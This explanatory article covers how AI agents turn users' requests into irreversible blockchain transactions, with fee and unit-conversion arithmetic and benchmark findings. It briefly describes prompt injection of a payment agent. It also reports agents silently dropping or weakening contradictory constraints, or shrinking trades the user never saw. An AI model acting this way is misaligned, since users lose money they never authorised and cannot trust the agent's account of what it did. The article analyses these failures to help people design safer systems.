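# AI agents that spend money on blockchains: how unclear or conflicting instructions lead to unintended transactions

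## What does an AI agent need in order to spend money on a blockchain?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that can plan several steps and call other software to carry them out. During 2026 several wallet companies released tools that let such agents prepare or make cryptocurrency payments. A user types an instruction such as "swap 100 USDC for ETH", and the agent works out a transaction that should do this. The agent needs current information about the blockchain, a correctly formatted transaction, enough money for the payment and the network's fee, and a signature from the account that holds the money. The signature matters most for safety because very little can stop the payment once the transaction is signed.

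*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, traces the central difficulty to a mismatch between language models and blockchains. A language model may produce different answers to the same request, while a blockchain executes any valid transaction the same way every time and cannot undo it. A wrong transaction can therefore cause a permanent financial loss, whereas a wrong answer from an ordinary web service, such as a weather forecast, usually does little harm.

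### Accounts, keys and transactions

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together under shared rules, and that anyone can read or use. Most of the examples below run on Ethereum, a public blockchain whose currency is ether (ETH). A user's Ethereum account has an address, which is a string of 42 characters, and a private key, which is a very long secret number from which software derives the address. Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* compares the address to an account number and the private key to a password. Unlike a password, though, the private key of an ordinary account can't be reset, and anyone who has a copy of it controls the money.

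The key produces signatures, which are pieces of data that only the holder of the key can make and that anyone can check against the address. A wallet is the application or device that manages the keys and signs with them. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the Ethereum developer documentation, explains that the funds stay on the ledger, not in the wallet, and that users hold only keys.

A transaction is a signed instruction to change the ledger. It contains the recipient's address, an amount, limits on the fee, and a serial number called a nonce. The sender's software broadcasts it to the network, where it waits among other pending transactions until a validator, one of the computers that add new blocks to the ledger, includes it in a block. The fee pays for the computation, which the network measures in units of gas. *Transactions*, from the same documentation, works through a case in which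 Bob sends Alice 1 ETH. A simple transfer uses 21,000 units of gas. At a base fee of 190 gwei per unit and a tip of 10 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH), Bob pays

(190 + 10) × 21,000 = 4,200,000 gwei = 0.0042 ETH,

so 1.0042 ETH leaves Bob's account. The network destroys the base fee and the validator keeps the tip. An agent with plenty of dollars in its account and no ETH therefore cannot make even a small payment, unless someone else sponsors the fee or the exchange accepts it in another currency.

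Once later blocks have confirmed a block, the network treats it as "finalized". Changing it would then require an attack on the whole network costing many billions of dollars, according to *Transactions*. No bank can recall the payment, so a confirmed transfer is usually irreversible. The recipient may choose to return the money, but the agent cannot force a stranger to do so, and nobody can return money from an address to which nobody has the key.

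### Tokens, contracts and swaps

A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs when a transaction calls it. It has an address like any other account but no private key, and its code alone determines what it does with money. Smart contracts also record the balances of tokens, which are units of value other than the network's own currency. USDC, for instance, is a token designed to be worth one US dollar.

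Most tokens on Ethereum follow a common interface, *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015). Token contracts count in whole numbers, and each contract can publish how many decimal places to apply. USDC has six, so 100 USDC is 100,000,000 in the contract's units, and software that assumes ETH's eighteen places would be wrong by a factor of a trillion. Ticker symbols are optional and don't have to be unique, so software has to identify a token by its contract address, although people nearly always ask for it by its symbol.

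The interface includes a function called approve, which creates a token allowance, a standing permission for another address or contract to move up to a stated amount of the user's tokens. The holder of the allowance can withdraw repeatedly until the total reaches that amount. If a user grants an allowance of 10,000 USDC for a 100 USDC trade, the other contract can still withdraw the remaining 9,900 USDC after the trade.

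Exchanges such as Uniswap use allowances to take payment. A Uniswap pool is a contract that holds reserves of two tokens, and a user swaps by paying in one token and taking out the other. *How Uniswap Works* describes the simplest form, in which the contract sets the price so that the product of the two reserves, x × y, stays constant apart from fees. A trade that is large relative to the pool therefore gets a worse price.

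### Ordering steps or ordering an outcome

A user who trades directly with a pool signs a transaction that fixes every step. The user can instead sign an intent, which states the desired result and leaves the steps to a solver, a program or party that finds transactions meant to satisfy the stated conditions. Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn (2023), in *Intent-Based Architecture and Their Risks*, summarize an intent as "I want X and I'm willing to pay up to C". More precisely, they write, a signed transaction allows one computational path from a given state of the ledger, while an intent allows any path that satisfies certain constraints.

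This freedom lets a solver look for a better price than the user would have found, but it also carries a risk. Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn observe that users tend to lose money to other market participants when their transactions give whoever executes them a lot of discretion, for example through loose price limits.

CoW Protocol, an exchange that uses solvers to fill orders, calls the signed message an "intent". It is safer to distinguish the intent, which is the outcome a user wants, stated without the steps for reaching it, from the signed order, which is somebody's attempt to write that outcome down. If an agent writes the order, a solver can fill it exactly as written and still not produce the outcome the user wanted.

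### One request from instruction to settlement

A user with USDC in an Ethereum account might ask an agent to "swap 100 USDC for ETH". While this is only an instruction, the user can withdraw it, and the agent can decline it or ask a question. The request specifies what to sell, how much to sell and what to buy, but not the smallest acceptable amount of ETH, the time limit, the exchange or even the network, since USDC exists on several.

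The model next has to turn the sentence into constraints, which are conditions that the transaction or its result must satisfy. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses each constraint as a true-or-false test on the state of the blockchain after execution. The constraints must be precise. In CoW Protocol's *How Intents Are Formed*, even a request for a price quote includes the contract addresses of both tokens, the amount in the token's smallest units, the trader's address, the address that will receive the proceeds, a field that fixes either the amount sold or the amount bought, and a lifetime in seconds (1,800 in the published example).

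Suppose the quote is 0.04 ETH after fees and the slippage tolerance is 1%. Slippage tolerance is how far a trade's output may fall below the quoted amount before the trade fails, so the order's minimum output is 0.04 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0396 ETH. The full constraints might then be to sell 100 USDC and receive at least 0.0396 ETH at the user's own address within half an hour. The user specified only the 100 USDC and the two currencies, and the model or the software's default settings supplied the rest. If the product displays the constraints, the user can object at this stage. If it does not, the only safeguard is whatever checks the developer has placed between the model and the wallet.

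The agent then builds the transaction. A direct trade with a pool may take two transactions: an approval that lets the exchange's contract take 100 USDC, and a call that performs the swap and includes the minimum output and the deadline as arguments. In *EVM-QuestBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on such tasks, with requests as brief as "Swap 0.1 BNB to USDT", and warn that one incorrect address, unit or deadline can cause an irreversible loss. A simulation, which is a trial run on a copy of the blockchain's state, shows the balances and allowances the transaction would produce, so it can catch such an error before any money is lost. A person can also catch it if the wallet translates the transaction from raw hexadecimal code into a readable line. *Transactions* gives the example "Swap 1000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH" (WETH is ETH in token form).

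The transaction must then be signed, and whoever controls the key can refuse to sign it. That may be a person with a hardware device, or a separate service that holds one share of a divided key and refuses to help sign payments that break its rules. A smart account, which is a wallet run by contract code, can also reject an operation that the agent has already signed. Once the signed transaction has gone out to the network, the user can only try to replace it. Each account can execute only one transaction with a given nonce, so the wallet can send a harmless transaction with the same nonce and a higher fee. This works only if the replacement gets into a block before the original does, which often leaves the user only seconds to act.

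The remaining checks run automatically at settlement. According to Uniswap's *Swaps*, a trade reverts, meaning that all its effects on the ledger are cancelled, if the output would fall below the signed minimum or the deadline has passed. The user still pays for the gas consumed. On the solver route, solvers compete to fill the order, and the winner builds and signs the settlement transaction and moves the user's USDC using an allowance, as CoW Protocol's *Introduction* explains. A settlement contract first verifies the user's signature and the order's conditions. If no solver can deliver 0.0396 ETH in time, the order expires. CoW Protocol's *Intents* lists having no fees for failed transactions as one of the design's advantages.

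All these late checks compare the trade with the signed numbers, not with the user's typed request. If the agent had misplaced the decimal point and set the minimum at 0.00396 ETH, the contract would enforce that figure just as strictly, and a trade at a tenth of the fair price would settle without an error message. A careful agent may discover the mistake afterwards by comparing the new balances with what the user asked for, but its only remedy on the ledger is another transaction, at the new price and with a new fee.

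### How much authority the agent has

Products differ mainly in who controls the signature. Some agents can only propose transactions. With the Ledger Agent Stack, which the hardware wallet maker Ledger launched in July 2026, agents can read balances and draft transactions on their own, but a person must confirm any sensitive action on a Ledger device, according to SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026). An attacker who takes over the agent's software still cannot move the funds. The protection against honest mistakes is weaker because it depends on the person noticing them. Algithami points out that transaction previews can be long and technical, that people read them under time pressure, and that approving every payment becomes tedious enough to push designers towards more automation.

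Other agents sign transactions themselves, within limits. Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, launched in February 2026, let the user limit how much an agent spends per session and the size of each transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. In other designs, a smart account enforces the limits, and the agent signs with a session key, a temporary key with restricted permissions. The user can't inspect each payment before it is made, but the limits cap the possible loss.

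An agent may also hold the key outright. Nothing on the blockchain then distinguishes the agent from the owner, and the agent can spend the account's entire balance. Algithami calls the key a bearer asset because possessing it is enough to authorize spending. The survey advises against giving the agent the key, even for agents that act without human approval. It recommends keeping the key in separate signing infrastructure, either divided among several parties or locked inside protected hardware that signs only after a policy check. Yang and colleagues used a similar separation in their tests: the model wrote the transaction, and a different program held the key and signed. This protects the key from the model but does not by itself prevent a badly built transaction from being signed.

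### What counts as an unintended transaction

An unintended transaction is a valid, executed transaction whose effect the user did not want. Its signature is genuine and it satisfies the network's rules, so the ledger contains no sign of anything wrong. A swap that reverts does not count, because it wastes a fee but leaves the user's tokens where they were. The definition depends on what the user wanted at the time, so if someone asks for ETH and receives it at a fair price, the transaction is intended even if the price then falls. If a user types 1,000 when they mean 100, the transaction is unintended even if the agent follows the instruction exactly, though the error is the user's.

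Taken literally, the definition would also cover many crimes, so it needs a restriction on the cause. It should include only transactions that begin with the user's own request and go wrong before they are signed, with no adversary involved. This excludes theft, because a thief who copies a private key signs payments that the user never requested.

A bug in a smart contract is a separate problem, because the agent may have built exactly the right transaction and the contract then mishandles the money. Xia and colleagues cite the lending protocol Moonwell, where a wrongly configured price feed led to a loss of $1.78 million. An AI coding tool had apparently contributed to a change in the affected component, although Moonwell's account did not blame AI-written code. Either way, the fault was in the protocol, and no agent had misread a customer's instructions.

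The hardest distinction to make is between an agent that errs and one that an attacker has deceived. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page or another source that the agent will read, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The resulting payment can look just like a misreading. Similarly, an agent may buy the wrong one of two tokens that share a symbol. This is an honest error if both tokens are legitimate, but deception if a scammer created the second one to catch careless buyers. The agent makes the same mistake both times, and the ledger alone doesn't show which happened because it records only the token, the amount and a valid signature.

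## How does a language model turn a request into transaction constraints?

An exchange contract can only check a trade against the numbers in the signed order, so those numbers have to be right before anyone signs. When a user types a request to an agent, a language model produces most of these numbers. Xia and colleagues formalize this step in their Agent-Blockchain Interaction Model (ABIM), which separates it from finding a suitable transaction and from deciding whether the agent may send it.

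### The Agent-Blockchain Interaction Model

ABIM treats a blockchain as a machine that moves from one state to the next. A state, s, records every balance and all contract data at one moment, and S is the set of all valid states. T is the set of all well-formed transactions. When the network executes a transaction t in state s, the transition function δ gives the new state, δ(s, t). If t is invalid in that state, for example because the account cannot cover the payment, there is no new state, written δ(s, t) = ⊥.

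Three more functions connect the user's request to the ledger. The intent function does the translation:

I: NL → 2^Constraint

NL is the set of natural-language texts, and 2^Constraint is the collection of all possible sets of constraints. The function therefore takes one request, nl, and returns one constraint set, C. Each constraint c in C is a true-or-false test on a state. A solver then looks for transactions that will pass the tests:

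solv: 2^Constraint × S → T*

It takes C and the current state s and returns a sequence of transactions, t̄ = (t₁, …, tₖ). T* is the set of all such sequences. Finally, a permission policy rules on each transaction:

P: A × T × S → {allow, deny}

Here A is the set of agents. The policy takes the current state as an input, so it can block a payment after a session key has expired or a spending limit has been reached. ABIM also has components that check proofs of correct computation and assign rewards and penalties, but the translation doesn't use them.

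Suppose a user who holds 5,000 USDC and 1 ETH asks to swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.398 ETH. Leaving the network fee aside, the constraint set might be:

c₁: the account holds at least 4,000 USDC
c₂: the account holds at least 1.398 ETH

Each test takes only the state after execution as input, so the language model has to write the starting balances into the constraints, and it can get them wrong. If it used an old balance and the account really held 6,000 USDC, c₁ would let a solver spend 2,000.

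### What solver faithfulness leaves out

Xia and colleagues require solvers to be faithful, which they define as follows:

c(δ*(s, t̄)) = true for every c in C, where C = I(nl) and t̄ = solv(C, s)

The symbol δ* means applying δ to each transaction in order. Executing the solver's transactions from the current state must lead to a state that passes every test in the constraint set.

The condition uses the request nl only as the input that produced C and does not require C to match what the user meant. If the language model leaves out c₂, a solver can take 1,000 USDC, deliver 0.1 ETH and still be faithful, although the user has lost three quarters of the money. If the constraint set is empty, any sequence of valid transactions is faithful.

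Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the intent function produces well-formed constraint sets, whereas a language model may in practice produce ambiguous or contradictory ones. The problem is wider than this, because a set that contains only c₁ is wrong even though it is well formed, unambiguous and consistent.

Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, argues that no software layer between the agent and the ledger can decide whether a transaction matches the user's intent. Yin proves that a session in a working wallet system either changes nothing on the ledger or carries out exactly the displayed transaction, exactly once, but somebody still has to judge whether that transaction is the right one.

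Permission rules are easier to guarantee than faithfulness. ABIM requires that a forbidden transaction have no effect: if P(a, t, s) = deny for an agent a in A, then δ(s, t) = ⊥. Xia and colleagues say a blockchain can, in principle, enforce this rule itself, for example through the code of a smart account. They describe faithfulness as a goal that protocol logic alone cannot enforce and that depends on incentives, such as competition between solvers and deposits that a dishonest solver can lose.

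Exchange contracts already reject trades below a minimum output, but faithfulness also requires the solver to reach a satisfactory state for every constraint set, and no contract can make a solver find a good trade. ABIM also leaves out other people's transactions, which may change prices between the solver's calculation and the execution. A price limit therefore protects the user more reliably if it is written into the transaction, because the contract will check it against the state at execution.

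### One request, field by field

In *INTENT2TX*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test collection from 300 days of Ethereum transactions. Models given no worked examples got at most 6% of the single-step transactions entirely right. For a request such as "Swap 1,000 USDC for ETH with minimal slippage", the model must return a JSON object, which is text in which every value has a label. The schema, or set of required labels, covers the contract's name and address, the function to call, the function's parameters and their types, and the amount of ETH to send with the call. The type "address" means a blockchain address, and "uint256" means a non-negative whole number that fits in 256 bits.

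The table shows one possible answer. It uses Uniswap's version 2 router, a contract that passes trades to the pools, and assumes a quote of 0.4 ETH and a slippage tolerance of 0.5%.

| Field | Type | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| contract | text | UniswapV2Router02 | Invented: the user named no exchange |
| contract_address | text | 0x7a25…488D | Looked up |
| function | text | swapExactTokensForETH | Given in substance: sell a stated amount of a token for ETH |
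| amountIn | uint256 | 1000000000 | Given, then converted to smallest units |
| amountOutMin | uint256 | 398000000000000000 | Invented tolerance, applied to a looked-up quote |
| path | list of addresses | USDC (0xA0b8…eb48), WETH (0xC02a…6Cc2) | Tokens given, addresses looked up, direct route invented |
| to | address | The user's own address | Looked up, on the assumption that the ETH should go to the same account |
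| deadline | uint256 | Current time in seconds plus 1,800 | Invented |
| value | number, in ETH | 0 | Follows from the request: the user pays in USDC |

Many of the invented values are harmless. Someone who names no exchange probably does not care which one the agent uses, as long as the price is good. The slippage figure matters more, because it replaces the user's actual request for "minimal" slippage. "Minimal" means the least of all possible outcomes, but a constraint can only pass or fail a single outcome, so the language model has to substitute a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5%, the trade can go through for as little as 0.398 ETH, and with 5%, for as little as 0.38 ETH. The difference is worth 45 USDC at this price, yet both thresholds are valid. A threshold of zero would not help much, because the trade would fail if the price moved against the user at all.

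Sample code can be a bad guide to setting the minimum output. Uniswap's developer tutorial *Single Swaps* sets it to zero to keep the example simple, and warns that doing so in a real product is "a significant risk". A language model that copied the example without the warning would produce an order that could execute at any price.

The choice of function also determines which other values someone must supply. The version 3 function in the tutorial needs a pool's fee tier (3000, for instance, means 0.3%). In the tutorial's example it pays out WETH, which a user who wanted plain ETH would then have to convert. The function also has an optional price limit, but Uniswap warns that setting it can cause the contract to sell less than the stated amount. An agent that used the limit to meet a request for "minimal slippage" could therefore sell perhaps 700 of the 1,000 USDC the user asked it to sell.

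The accuracy of the looked-up fields depends on their source. Pan and colleagues gave every language model an address book of common tokens and exchanges, so that poor memory for 42-character addresses would not lower its score. This was not enough for less common contracts. In one task, Ministral 14B, a small model, got the order of the steps right but had no address for the contract and filled in the null address, which is all zeros.

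The swap also needs a token approval first, and the user did not specify the size of that allowance either. An allowance of 1,000 USDC is enough for this trade.

Schemas like this one still differ between products and tests. Algithami proposes a shared Transaction Intent Schema that would let different systems exchange unambiguous statements of a goal. A common format would make missing fields easier to detect, but it would not show whether a value came from the user or from a guess.

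### Converting amounts to a token's smallest units

Because token contracts count in whole numbers, software has to multiply the amount that the user typed by a power of ten:

units = amount × 10^d

Here d is the token's number of decimal places. USDC has 6, while DAI, another token designed to be worth one dollar, has 18:

1,000 USDC = 1,000 × 10^6 = 1,000,000,000 units
1,000 DAI = 1,000 × 10^18 = 1,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 units

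The damage from a wrong conversion depends on the direction of the error and the field it affects. If the agent uses 18 decimal places for a payment of 1,000 USDC, it orders a transfer of a quadrillion dollars. The standard by Vogelsteller and Buterin recommends that token contracts reject transfers larger than the sender's balance, so this one should fail and cost only the network fee. But the standard sets no such condition for approvals, so the same mistake in an approval would go through and give the other contract an effectively unlimited token allowance.

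Errors that make an amount too small also tend to go through. If the agent uses 6 decimal places for a payment of 1,000 DAI, the recipient gets a billionth of a DAI, and the user can send the rest later. The same error is far more dangerous in a minimum output, where it turns 0.398 ETH into 398,000 of ETH's smallest units, less than a trillionth of an ETH. The user's 1,000 USDC can then sell at almost any price. One extra zero on a $1,000 payment may be worse than twelve, because the account may well be able to pay $10,000 but not a quadrillion dollars.

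The agent should therefore look up the number of decimal places rather than assume it. The Ethereum developer forum thread *ERC20 Default decimals* notes that the OpenZeppelin contract library uses 18 unless the token's developer overrides it, and includes a sample token with no decimal places. The ERC20 standard does not require token contracts to publish this number, and if a contract omits it, the agent has no reliable basis for the conversion.

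Even when a language model uses the right number of decimal places, it can get the arithmetic wrong. When Pan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to send 15,107,747.49 SPELL, a token with 18 decimal places, it dropped the 0.49. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B skipped the conversion and put a decimal fraction in a whole-number field, which software cannot encode as a transaction. In the same answer, it gave a 2025 trade a deadline in April 2022, which an exchange would have rejected as expired. The schema is also confusing because it counts ETH sent with a transaction in whole ETH but token amounts in their smallest units. Ordinary code can do these conversions exactly if the language model passes it the amount and the token.

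Rounding causes a smaller problem. In Yin's example of a request to deposit "all my USDC" at the exchange Hyperliquid, the account holds 54,331,159 units, which a wallet would show as 54.33 USDC. An agent that converted the displayed figure would send 54,330,000 units and leave 1,159 behind. If the display rounded a balance up, the transfer would exceed the balance and fail.

### Free generation, templates and restricted languages

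The more of a transaction a language model writes, the more of these mistakes it can make. At one extreme it writes everything, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues, where models produce program code that builds the transactions. The agent can then call any contract whose interface it knows and combine operations in ways no developer planned, but it can also get any address, function or number wrong. One of their tasks was to swap BNB for CAKE, add both tokens to an exchange's pool, and stake, or lock up, the resulting pool tokens for a reward. In one type of failure, the first two steps succeeded but the third failed because the staking address was wrong. The test gave such an attempt a base score of zero. A real user would have been left with pool tokens that earned no staking reward and could not have reversed the first two transactions.

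At the other extreme, the developer writes transaction templates in advance, with a few blanks for details such as the token to sell, the amount and the token to buy. The language model only chooses a template and fills in the blanks, while ordinary code supplies the contract address and converts the units. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends such templates, together with lists of approved assets and protocols, to limit ambiguity. It describes the result as a "bounded execution assistant" rather than a fully autonomous trader.

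An agent that relies on templates can do only what the developer foresaw. A swap template has no place for the staking step in the task above, so the agent must refuse, ask the user to split up the request, or carry out only the part that fits. A template can also hide a gap in the request. If it has a default slippage tolerance, the developer has chosen the figure for every user, including those who asked for "minimal" slippage. The language model can also still fill in the template incorrectly, for example by entering 10,000 where the user wrote 1,000.

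A restricted intent language lies between these extremes. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmnIntent*, the same group that built the test collection, designed one called ICL (Intent-Centric Language) for their OmniIntent system. An ICL program consists of statements with up to three parts: an optional trigger that says when to act, a transaction, and an optional "checking" clause with conditions that must hold at execution. The sample request could become:

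swap 1000 USDC from wallet[0x…] for ETH on Uniswap checking slippage < 0.005;

A language model or a form on a screen can produce this line of ICL, and a compiler, an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, turns it into a transaction. The language model no longer has to find contract addresses or write long whole numbers. A person can also read the line. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o write the same kinds of instruction in Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, the code for a swap was 3.7 times as long. An ICL program can contain a sequence of statements, so it can express multi-step strategies that a single swap template cannot.

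OmniIntent runs the compiler in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The user grants an allowance to an account whose key never leaves this environment. One stated goal of the design is for the transactions to do what the ICL program specifies. This guarantee is useful, but like solver faithfulness, it applies only after the language model has translated the request, so it can't catch a mistranslation. If the model mistakenly writes "10000 USDC", the compiler will still build a transaction for 10,000 USDC.

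The grammar makes the sample statement's protective checking clause optional, so a swap with no slippage limit is valid ICL. The swap statement also has no field for a minimum amount to receive, so a user who asks for "at least 0.398 ETH" has to rely on a slippage percentage or a condition on the wallet's balance.

The published grammar also has a small vocabulary of 12 assets and nine platforms, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot express arbitrary contract calls or unsupported operations between blockchains. To measure its coverage, they gave GPT-4o the grammar and 4,050 requests, many of them variations generated by a language model, and told it to answer "DISABLED" if the language could not express a request. GPT-4o produced valid ICL for 3,629 of them, or 89.6%. The share was 98.8% for swaps but only 47.9% for sales of NFTs (unique tokens that often represent artworks or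 collectibles). These figures measure only whether the output fits the grammar, so a translation that sold ETH for USDC when the user wanted the reverse would count as a success.

ICL leaves some vague requests to be interpreted at a later stage. Its grammar accepts words such as "rare", "popular" and "inexpensive" in an order to buy an NFT. The compiler passes these words to a decision module, which may rank the options by a formula or ask a language model to score them. In the published example, an investment fund orders a purchase for at most 80 ETH. The program sets that limit exactly but leaves the choice of what to buy to the module.

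## What happens when the constraints are ambiguous or contradictory?

Some requests have more than one meaning and others ask for something impossible, so even a language model that never misplaced a decimal point could not simply translate them. The hypothetical examples below all use a wallet that holds 1,000 USDC and 0.4 ETH. One ETH costs 2,500 USDC, so the wallet is worth 2,000 USDC in total. The examples ignore fees, except where an exchange pool's fee is part of the calculation.

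### Four kinds of defective request

An ambiguous request has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different transactions. For example, a user with 1,000 USDC and 0.4 ETH, worth $1,000, might tell an agent to "put half my money into ETH". If "money" means dollars, the agent should sell 500 USDC for 0.2 ETH. If it means the whole wallet, the agent should sell nothing, because ETH already makes up half of the wallet's value. The user could also mean that half of the wallet's value should move into ETH on top of what is already there, which would take all 1,000 USDC. If the wallet held 1,000 USDC and no ETH, all three readings would lead to the same sale of 500 USDC. An agent can therefore recognize this ambiguity only by working out what each reading would do to the actual balances.

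An underspecified request leaves out a value needed to build the transaction. For example, "buy some ETH" doesn't give the amount. Many such gaps, such as a missing deadline, are harmless. *DeFiFlowBench* (Kumar, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models plan cryptocurrency trades and presents a system that asks the user only if it would otherwise have to guess what trade the user wants, for instance because the request contains no recognizable token. The system fills in missing safety limits by itself.

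Some requests are both ambiguous and underspecified. Yin gives the example "Move my stables somewhere safer", where "stables" are stablecoins, tokens such as USDC designed to hold a fixed value. The user may own several stablecoins on several blockchains and doesn't name a destination. "Safer" could mean a blockchain that finalizes transactions faster, or anywhere other than a protocol the user has read something about.

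Constraints are contradictory when no outcome can satisfy all of them. "Swap all 1,000 USDC and keep 200 USDC" requires a final balance of both zero and at least 200, which is impossible at any ETH price. Without the word "all", an agent could follow the instruction in a wallet that held 1,200 USDC.

An infeasible request does not contradict itself, but the agent cannot fulfill it given the current state of the blockchain or the agent's current permissions. For example, "Buy 0.4 ETH for at most 800 USDC" is infeasible when ETH trades at 2,500 USDC, because 0.4 ETH then costs 1,000 USDC. It becomes feasible if the price falls to 2,000 USDC per ETH or less.

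The model of Xia and colleagues, in which each constraint is a test on the state after execution, makes the difference exact. Let F(C) be the set of states that pass every test in the constraint set C, and let R(s) be the set of states that the agent can reach from the present state s with the transactions it may send. Then:

contradictory: F(C) = ∅
infeasible: F(C) ≠ ∅, but F(C) ∩ R(s) = ∅

A better price, a deposit or a wider permission changes R(s), so it can rescue an infeasible request but never a contradictory one.

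Permissions and contract settings can matter as much as prices. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu et al., 2026) contains 510 tasks involving NFTs and defines a task as infeasible if the agent can't complete it with the accounts it can sign for, the contracts it knows about and its budget. In one task, the user wants to send Bob an NFT but keep the 50 USDC in an account attached to it. Whoever owns the NFT controls that account. If the account is unlocked, the agent can withdraw the money and then send the NFT. If it is locked, the agent has to stop, because sending the NFT would also give Bob the 50 USDC. Wang and colleagues made 231 pairs of tasks that have the same instruction but differ in one fact about the blockchain. In 220 of them, that fact changes whether the agent should carry out the request, stop or ask, so a program that read only the instruction would get at least one task in each of those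 pairs wrong.

Vague wording can also hide a contradiction. "Keep some dollars but put almost everything into ETH" is easy to satisfy if "some" means 50 USDC and impossible if it means 500. Researchers tend to exclude such cases from tests because they are hard to grade. In *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studied conflicting instructions in writing tasks, annotators revised any pair whose conflict was arguable, such as a limit of 150–200 words and an instruction to be "brief". *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise excludes constraints that are too vague to have a clear opposite. A model could therefore do well on these tests and still miss contradictions in the vague instructions people give to agents that control their wallets.

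### What each response does to the wallet

An agent that receives a request with ambiguous or contradictory constraints can guess what the user meant, change the constraints, wait, refuse, or ask for clarification. The table shows the results for three of the requests above.

| Response | "Put half my money into ETH" | "Swap all 1,000 USDC and keep 200 USDC" | "Buy 0.4 ETH for at most 800 USDC" |
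|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the meaning | Sells 500 USDC, or nothing | Sells 800 USDC for 0.32 ETH, reading "all" as "all the rest" | Takes 800 for an outdated price estimate and spends 1,000 USDC |
| Drop a constraint | Without "half", may sell any amount up to 1,000 USDC | Without "keep 200", sells 1,000 USDC for 0.4 ETH | Without the cap, spends 1,000 USDC for 0.4 ETH |
| Weaken a constraint | Sells 250 USDC as a compromise | Sells 900 USDC and keeps 100 | Reduces the amount and buys 0.32 ETH for 800 USDC |
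| Wait | Both readings remain | Stays impossible at any price | Becomes possible at 2,000 USDC per ETH or less |
| Refuse | Wallet unchanged | Wallet unchanged | Wallet unchanged |
| Ask | "Half of your USDC, or half of everything?" | "Sell 800 USDC, or all 1,000?" | "Spend 1,000 USDC, buy only 0.32 ETH, or wait?" |

The contradictory request is the easiest to guess at, because someone who writes "all" and then "keep 200" probably wants to sell 800 USDC. If that guess is wrong, the user can sell the other 200 USDC later. If the agent sells all 1,000 and the user wanted to keep 200, the user has to buy 200 USDC back and pay a second fee. Selling too little is usually easier to correct than selling too much, although the user still loses out if ETH rises in the meantime.

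Compromises can be worse than either alternative. Selling 250 USDC leaves the user with 750 USDC and 0.5 ETH, which fits no reading of "half my money". In the capped purchase, raising the cap slightly doesn't help, because 900 USDC buys only 0.36 ETH. The cap would have to rise to 1,000 USDC, which is everything the wallet has.

Waiting makes sense only for the capped purchase. The agent could place a limit order, which executes only at a stated price or better, but ETH would have to fall by a fifth before the order filled. That wouldn't help a user who needed 0.4 ETH today to pay somebody, and if the order fills three weeks later, the user may have other plans for the 800 USDC.

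Refusing protects the user's balances but can confuse the user. An agent that reads "half my money" as half the wallet also moves no money, so the agent needs to explain whether it has finished or given up, because the user can't tell from the balances.

The remaining option is for the agent to ask the user for clarification before acting, because only the user can settle the point. Yin argues that this is the correct response whenever a request does not determine a single transaction. Yin also points out that tests that reward task completion encourage agents to guess instead, since they count a plausible guess as a success and a refusal as a failure.

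Wang and colleagues wrote rules for when an agent should ask the user a question, because an agent that asked about everything would be tiresome. It should ask only when the request leaves open a decision that belongs to the user and changes the correct action, such as which of several matching tokens to use, whether to end another person's active rental, or whether to accept a price that differs from the one the user assumed. It should not ask about facts it can read from the blockchain, or out of general caution when a request is clear and safe.

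By these rules, the agent should stop and report that it can't buy 0.4 ETH for at most 800 USDC, because the user has already set the cap. If the user had written "buy 0.4 ETH, it should cost about 800 USDC", the agent should ask. In practice the two responses are similar, because a helpful report would mention that 800 USDC buys 0.32 ETH.

Asking the user to clarify also works only if the user is there to answer. Yin's wallet system includes agents that run on a schedule while the user is away. For these agents, a check on the scope of their permissions replaces the user's confirmation, and Yin concedes that this is weaker because it doesn't examine what the transaction does. An unattended agent with an unclear request can only hold off or follow a rule the user chose in advance.

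### Why a bad repair still produces a valid transaction

Language models often resolve contradictory instructions without telling the user. Research by He and colleagues found that models commonly followed some of the conflicting instructions and ignored the others. A user can reject an email drafted this way, but an agent with a wallet makes a payment that looks normal.

The reason is that a repair changes the constraint set until some reachable outcome satisfies it. For the capped purchase, the original tests on the final state are:

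c₁: the wallet holds at least 0.8 ETH
c₂: the wallet holds at least 200 USDC

If the agent drops c₂, it can spend 1,000 USDC and finish with 0.8 ETH and no USDC. If it lowers c₁ to 0.72 ETH, it can spend 800 USDC and finish with 0.72 ETH and 200 USDC. Both results pass the remaining tests, so a solver that delivers either is faithful by Xia and colleagues' definition. The later checks use only the repaired numbers, so the transaction passes those too. A simulation also succeeds, and somebody would notice the problem only by comparing the simulated result with the original request.

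Sometimes the network blocks a bad repair by luck. If the wallet held only 900 USDC, an attempt to spend 1,000 would fail. An agent might then shrink the trade to fit the balance, but Yin warns that this produces a transaction the user never saw. Yin's system instead refuses to sign and reports the shortfall.

Telling the user that an instruction can't be followed helps only if it happens before the payment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, states that a model that can't fulfill an instruction should say so and then try to follow the remaining ones. This is sensible for writing an email, but in the capped purchase the remaining instruction might be to buy 0.4 ETH at any price, and an explanation after the payment would be too late. The *Model Spec* does call for extra care with actions that are difficult to reverse.

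An agent can also satisfy the literal wording of a contradictory request by making an extra trade. It could sell all 1,000 USDC for 0.4 ETH, then buy back 200 USDC with 0.08 ETH. The wallet would finish with 200 USDC and 0.72 ETH, the same as if the agent had sold 800 USDC, but the user would have paid for two trades instead of one. This counts as keeping 200 USDC only if "keep" refers to the final balance rather than the balance throughout the process.

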